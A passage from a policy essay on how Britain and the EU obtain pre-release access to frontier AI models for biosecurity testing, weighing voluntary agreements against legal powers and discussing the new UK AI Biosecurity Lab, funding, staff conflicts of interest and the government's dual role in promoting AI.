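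A standard format would be useful and take little effort. It could require both groups' success rates and the number of participants, which UK AISI left out of its account of the protocol experiment. Naming the response in advance would make it harder for a company to weaken its safeguards just before a launch. But the company would still produce most of the evidence, and a standard format wouldn't show whether a test was too easy. Some of GovAI's proposals also depend on the AI Office issuing guidance or revising the Code.

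### Britain's case for voluntary access

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, has defended the voluntary system mainly by citing its results. He told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that UK AISI already received the main recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In August he said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

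He did not rule out a law. He said that if regulation came to seem the right tool, "of course, we will look at it", but he didn't want to end up "obsessing only with the mechanism". Both remarks are in ITPro's *Reports*, a summary of his interview with Reuters.

Weeks later Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI, which made the argument from results look weaker. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan said in an October speech that the government had spent several weeks working with Washington and the developers to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release, including at a meeting of AI companies at Dumfries House in Scotland. The effort seems to have worked, but ministers had needed Washington's help to keep what they had described in the summer as an established advantage.

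Narayan also promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release systems they couldn't adequately control, but the legislation he described was narrower. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports planned amendments to a cybersecurity bill, on matters such as how organisations identify and report serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

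In Parliament, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has pressed for a broader law. It called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in 2026, citing the limits of voluntary cooperation. If such a law required testing, it would have to specify what companies must submit. eWeek asks whether a test should cover only the underlying model or also an agent with tools and network access. This matters in biology too, because tools can sharply raise a model's score, as they did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on DNA sequences.

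### Would a law get testers more or less?

| | EU AI Act | UK AISI's agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on access? | The Commission, on the grounds in Article 92 | The developer |
| How deep can access go? | As deep as employees' access | As deep as the developer allows |
| Is there a test before release? | Not routinely by the Commission | Usually, but Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 |
| What can follow a bad result? | Required fixes, fines, restriction or recall | Whatever the developer decides |
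| What biology testing is public? | None under Article 92 so far | Industry trends and some safeguard tests |

Supporters of voluntary access can point to the depth of access in 2025, when Anthropic shared its record of known vulnerabilities. A company might hesitate to share such a record with an official who could use it as evidence for a fine. It might route every question through its lawyers and hand over only what the request specified. Testers learn a great deal from engineers who want to help, and that willingness is hard to require by law.

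The European experience gives this view some support. In July 2026, weeks before its powers took effect, the EU was still relying on negotiated access to American models, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*. Britain seems to have had better access, even with no such powers on the way. But UK AISI also had a long head start, more specialists and close ties with the US government, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the law.

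The claim that trust produces faster fixes is less convincing. Companies patched the faults that UK AISI and CAISI found because leaving them open would have been dangerous and embarrassing, and both would still be true under a law. A law would also help when a company would rather not fix a fault, and testers with a legal right to the next model would have less reason to worry about offending the company.

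In a hypothetical case, companies voluntarily share 90% of dangerous models, and testers with their willing cooperation find the problem in 80% of those, catching 72% of all dangerous models. If a law brings in every model but grudging cooperation cuts the success rate to 60%, testers catch 60%. At these success rates, the voluntary system catches more as long as companies share more than 75% of the dangerous models. Companies could share far more than 75% of all their models and still share less than 75% of the dangerous ones, because they have most reason to hold back models they expect to do badly.

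A regulator can also combine compulsion with cooperation. The AI Office talks to companies first and can use its powers if talks fail. The prospect of a formal order may make the talks more productive, but it is too early to know whether it does, because the Office has had these powers only since August and hasn't publicly used the strongest of them.

European law would not necessarily prevail over an American order. Anthropic cut off access to two models in June to comply with such an order. *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (The Star, 2026) quotes Virkkunen's reply that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". The Commission's access powers were not yet in force. If they had been, they would more likely have left Anthropic unable to obey both sides than given the Commission access to the models. Britain would have even less leverage, because companies would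 lose fewer customers by leaving its market.

If Britain legislates, it could preserve some of the trust between companies and UK AISI by separating testing from enforcement. A regulator would have the power to demand access to a model and penalise companies that refused, while UK AISI would do the testing. The law could bar the regulator from fining a company for a fault it had disclosed to UK AISI and promptly fixed. Engineers could then show UK AISI a half-finished filter without creating evidence against their employer. UK AISI would still need to tell the regulator about a serious danger that a company refused to fix, so companies would probably be somewhat more guarded than in 2025.

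## The UK AI Biosecurity Lab and the argument about state capacity

Britain has given UK AISI no legal right to test models, but it is spending more on biological security. On 24 October 2026 the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will use AI to defend against disease, and its announced tasks don't include testing frontier models. The lab is a good example for people who think government work in this field mainly builds state capacity, meaning the staff, knowledge and tools a government needs to act on its own.

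### What the lab will do

According to the government's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, the lab's first two tasks are to help detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. Its partners include Britain's public health, animal health and defence science agencies. It will also work with the medicines regulator on rules for AI-designed drugs.

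OpenAI pledged £100 million in computing power, model credits (prepaid use of its models) and access to its most capable relevant models. The pledge comes through Rosalind Biodefense, its programme sponsoring the use of its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, to build defensive tools. Anthropic pledged up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London company that builds AI for biology, offered help with research.

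The lab will be an independent non-profit, and the government hopes philanthropists will add to its funding. UK AISI, by contrast, is part of the government.

| | UK AISI | AI Biosecurity Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Testing models and safeguards | Detecting threats and developing countermeasures |
| Legal form | Part of the Cabinet Office | Independent non-profit |
| Public money | £360 million, plus £120 million announced in October | £100 million |
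| What companies provide | Models to test and some internal information | Up to £200 million in credits, access and support |

The same funding package included £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. With the lab's £100 million, that makes £165 million for biological defence. UK AISI's extra £120 million must also cover hacking and other risks. Even if the institute spent all of it on biology, more of the new public money would go to defence against disease than to testing models.

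### Will the lab test models?

The UK AI Biosecurity Lab probably won't test frontier models. The government's announcement doesn't mention testing, and refers to UK AISI only as an example of a body that can recruit technical talent and move quickly. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, says that UK AISI tests the most powerful models before release, while the lab will detect and track threats.

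Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes a second objective for the lab, which is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. That would be much closer to testing, but the government's own description doesn't go that far. The official mission does include helping Britain to "prevent" biological threats, which could include testing. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reported that details of the remit had yet to emerge, so ministers could still add testing.

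The lab would be an awkward choice of tester because it would be judging the products of two companies that may supply two-thirds of its initial resources. It could still help UK AISI indirectly, because its scientists will use frontier models for real research and find practical failures in the models' advice that written questions can easily miss.

The lab itself may also need checking. The companies promise it trusted access to their models, and GovAI has complained that developers pay inconsistent attention to the risks of trusted access programmes.

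### The case for capacity

Ministers and officials have been fairly open about wanting the knowledge for government. When the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, the science department (DSIT) described the institute's task in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* as building evidence to "help policymakers to keep the country safe". According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, UK AISI gave two purposes for its safeguard work with OpenAI and Anthropic, and the first was to better equip governments.

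Steph Guerra, a biologist who worked at the White House and then at NIST, used similar terms in a RAND podcast (2026), saying she had built up the federal government's "capacity to evaluate AI models for national security vulnerabilities". She now leads research at RAND on how to prevent pandemics at least ten times as severe as COVID-19. Her team proposes nine layers of defence, because an attacker may get around any one of them. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) is similarly broad. It covers the risks of general-purpose models under prevention, and also includes plans for detecting an attack, tracing its source and recovering from it.

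On this view, testing models is one part of biosecurity. An attacker might use a model that no government has tested, or no AI at all, but early warning works whatever the source of an outbreak. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report from July, describes a "Biothreats Radar" that 14 departments and agencies use to follow outbreaks. It also describes a hospital programme that identifies respiratory infections from genetic material in an average of seven hours, compared with two to three days for standard tests.

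Better defences can reduce harm without providing any assurance about a model. If a model added a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an outbreak that would kill 100,000 people, the expected toll would be 100 deaths a year. Faster detection and vaccines that halved the deaths in any outbreak would reduce that to 50. People would be safer, but they would have no better reason to believe a developer's claim that its model added no risk.

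Good information can also help officials avoid overreacting. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, recalls a night in 2023 when H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden immediately. Panjabi's team had already agreed that sustained spread between people would signal an emergency. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from earlier years, found no unusual rise, and advised waiting.

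### How the same staff could provide a check

People who see the institutes as an outside check can accept nearly all of this. A government without trained testers could not check a company's claims, and Guerra says she built a capacity to evaluate models while at NIST. Sunak, who founded UK AISI, wanted democratic institutions to do the checking. In its account of an agreement with Australia, Anthropic writes that early access has helped governments form "an independent view" of where AI is heading and helped developers make their models safer. Anthropic has an interest in defending voluntary access, but the repairs that followed the 2025 safeguard tests support its claim about safer models.

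Panjabi wants independent evaluators to attack models before release, so that the public doesn't have to depend on what companies volunteer. He also wants governments to settle in advance what each kind of bad result will trigger. One of his warning signs is evidence that someone without advanced training used AI to solve laboratory problems that once needed an expert's judgment. He agrees with Bill Gates that AI crossed a biological threshold in 2026, and complains that nothing followed because nobody had decided what should. Staff and tools can't solve that problem, because even if UK AISI found the evidence Panjabi describes, the developer would still decide what to do about it under present arrangements.

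The choice of what to measure also matters. The Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University points out that the leading companies already run many complex biosecurity evaluations. It advises CAISI to start with the outcomes it most wants to prevent, work out which model abilities could lead to them, and write tests for those abilities. A government that did this would be less likely to spend money repeating the companies' tests.

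UK AISI's researchers also don't learn how the leading models are trained, according to the New York Times report on the institute. Without that information, they would struggle to tell whether a developer had removed hazardous biology from the training data, or whether that data included test questions.

### Have private findings changed a release or a policy?

Companies have repaired their safeguards after government tests, but no government biology test is publicly known to have delayed or stopped a release. A company might have quietly postponed a launch after a private warning, but it would have had some reason to disclose this later, since OpenAI and Anthropic both chose to publicise the repairs.

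The evidence that UK AISI's research has influenced policy is suggestive at best. In a May 2026 announcement, DSIT (2026) claimed that the research "continues to inform UK policymaking", but did not name a decision. According to the July progress report, the UK government expects UK AISI's second trends report to inform policy on AI and biology. The government is also considering laws to reduce the risks from AI-enabled biology, and whether to make its guidance on screening DNA orders a legal duty. UK AISI's findings could easily have influenced these plans, but the government doesn't connect the plans to any test result.

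The institute's influence on other governments is easier to see. Jade Leung, then its chief technology officer, met government leaders in Australia in 2025, and Australia opened its own AI security centre the next year. In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering rules similar to the British approach for vetting models. Other governments evidently valued the expertise, but this doesn't show that a test changed what happened to any model.

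Private briefings may give a minister well-founded confidence, but UK AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so the public would have to rely on the minister's word. The government could at least name the decisions that the tests influenced. If a biology result led ministers to tighten the rules on DNA orders, for example, they could say so without describing the result. That would be good evidence that the tests matter, though it would give the public little assurance about any particular model.

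### Dependence on company contributions

TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* points out that the lab will have to spend its credits on the companies' own models. The pledge therefore costs the companies less than its face value. If a company spends 40p to provide £1 of model use, £200 million in credits would cost £80 million. The lab gets the full value only if it would have bought that much from these two companies anyway.

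A lab that builds its methods around donated models also finds it harder to switch suppliers, and the donors could reduce its access later. Anthropic made its pledge less than two months after it released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI. As long as the lab doesn't test models, this dependence affects its research more than it affects any government check. But the government wants both credits for the lab and early access for UK AISI, so it has two reasons to stay on good terms with the companies.

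The best reply is that taxpayers fund UK AISI, so a company that disliked its findings could not cut its budget by withdrawing a grant. Private organisations are often more exposed to this risk. Scientific American reported that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, had received an OpenAI grant for work on monitoring the misuse of AI in biology. OpenAI committed $1 million in total to that round of grants, and each recipient could also get up to $1 million in credits.

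Public funding doesn't give the institute models to test, however. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, acknowledged in 2025 that its work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with the leading companies (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). Britain couldn't easily build its own models either. Anthropic alone had operating expenses of more than $12 billion (about £9 billion) last year, according to CNA, and the extra money for UK AISI is little more than 1% of that.

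### Staff and shares

UK AISI recruits from the intelligence agencies, universities and AI companies. People who have built frontier models know where those models tend to fail, so a rule against hiring them would make the institute nominally more independent but worse at testing.

Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many gave up pay packages worth millions, which is decent evidence that they don't join for the money. But some call the job a "tour of duty", which implies that they expect to leave, and the companies they have been testing are obvious future employers. Even an honest tester might hesitate to embarrass one of those companies.

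Matt Clifford, the prime minister's former AI adviser, now leads international affairs at Anthropic. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) quotes him praising the government's "foresight" in opening the lab. Hindustan Times also notes that Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, who co-led the computer-based study of novices while at Scale AI, joined OpenAI in June. These moves show how few people work in this field and how often the same people appear on different sides of it. Neither move suggests wrongdoing, and Zhang's study was not good publicity for the companies' safeguards.

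Financial interests are easier to deal with. Ian Hogarth, UK AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined the institute. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and as of May 2026 might soon be worth $900 billion. Hogarth's stake would have grown by a smaller multiple, because new investment dilutes existing shareholders, but he still gave up a great deal of money. His sale is the best public evidence that UK AISI takes financial conflicts of interest seriously.

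One person's decision does not set a policy for other testers, and the general civil service rules on outside interests and later employment, though public, weren't written for people who test AI models. UK AISI could strengthen its case by publishing how it handles three situations: a tester who owns shares in an AI company, a recruit asked to test a former employer's model, and a tester who is negotiating for a job with a developer. The EU has published criteria of this kind for the outside experts who test models for the Commission. The lab needs rules too, particularly for its scientific advisory committee, which will include people from industry.

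### A government that also promotes AI

In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government abolished the science department and moved UK AISI to the Cabinet Office. Responsibility for AI strategy and for the civil service's use of AI moved with it, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. A new AI Taskforce, also at the centre of government, has the job of using AI for growth. In September Leung became both vice-chair of UK AISI and security adviser to the taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

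The old department, DSIT, had also mixed the two aims. Its press release on the institute's change of name also announced an agreement with Anthropic to help the economy grow. Anthropic later worked with the department on an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. In March 2025, the department's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* promoted UK AISI's £5 million research fund as a way to raise public confidence and increase the use of AI.

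A government that wants public confidence in AI for the sake of growth has a reason to prefer favourable test results. Assurance requires a tester equally willing to report unfavourable ones, and a department that buys from the company being tested may be uncomfortable doing so.

The government answers that AI will bring economic benefits only if the country can withstand the threats it creates. This argument has some merit, since an AI-assisted attack would damage the industry far more than a critical test report. Leung's two jobs might also help, by bringing test findings directly to the people who write policy. UK AISI also published unflattering research on Mythos 5 after the move, which is reassuring, but that research concerned hacking tests. Outsiders couldn't tell if the institute had softened an unpublished biology result.

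The reorganisation also showed how easily a government can put its capacity at risk. Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, and Clifford called the abolition of the department "a big mistake", according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The extra £120 million will help UK AISI replace people who leave, but it can't come close to matching the companies' pay.
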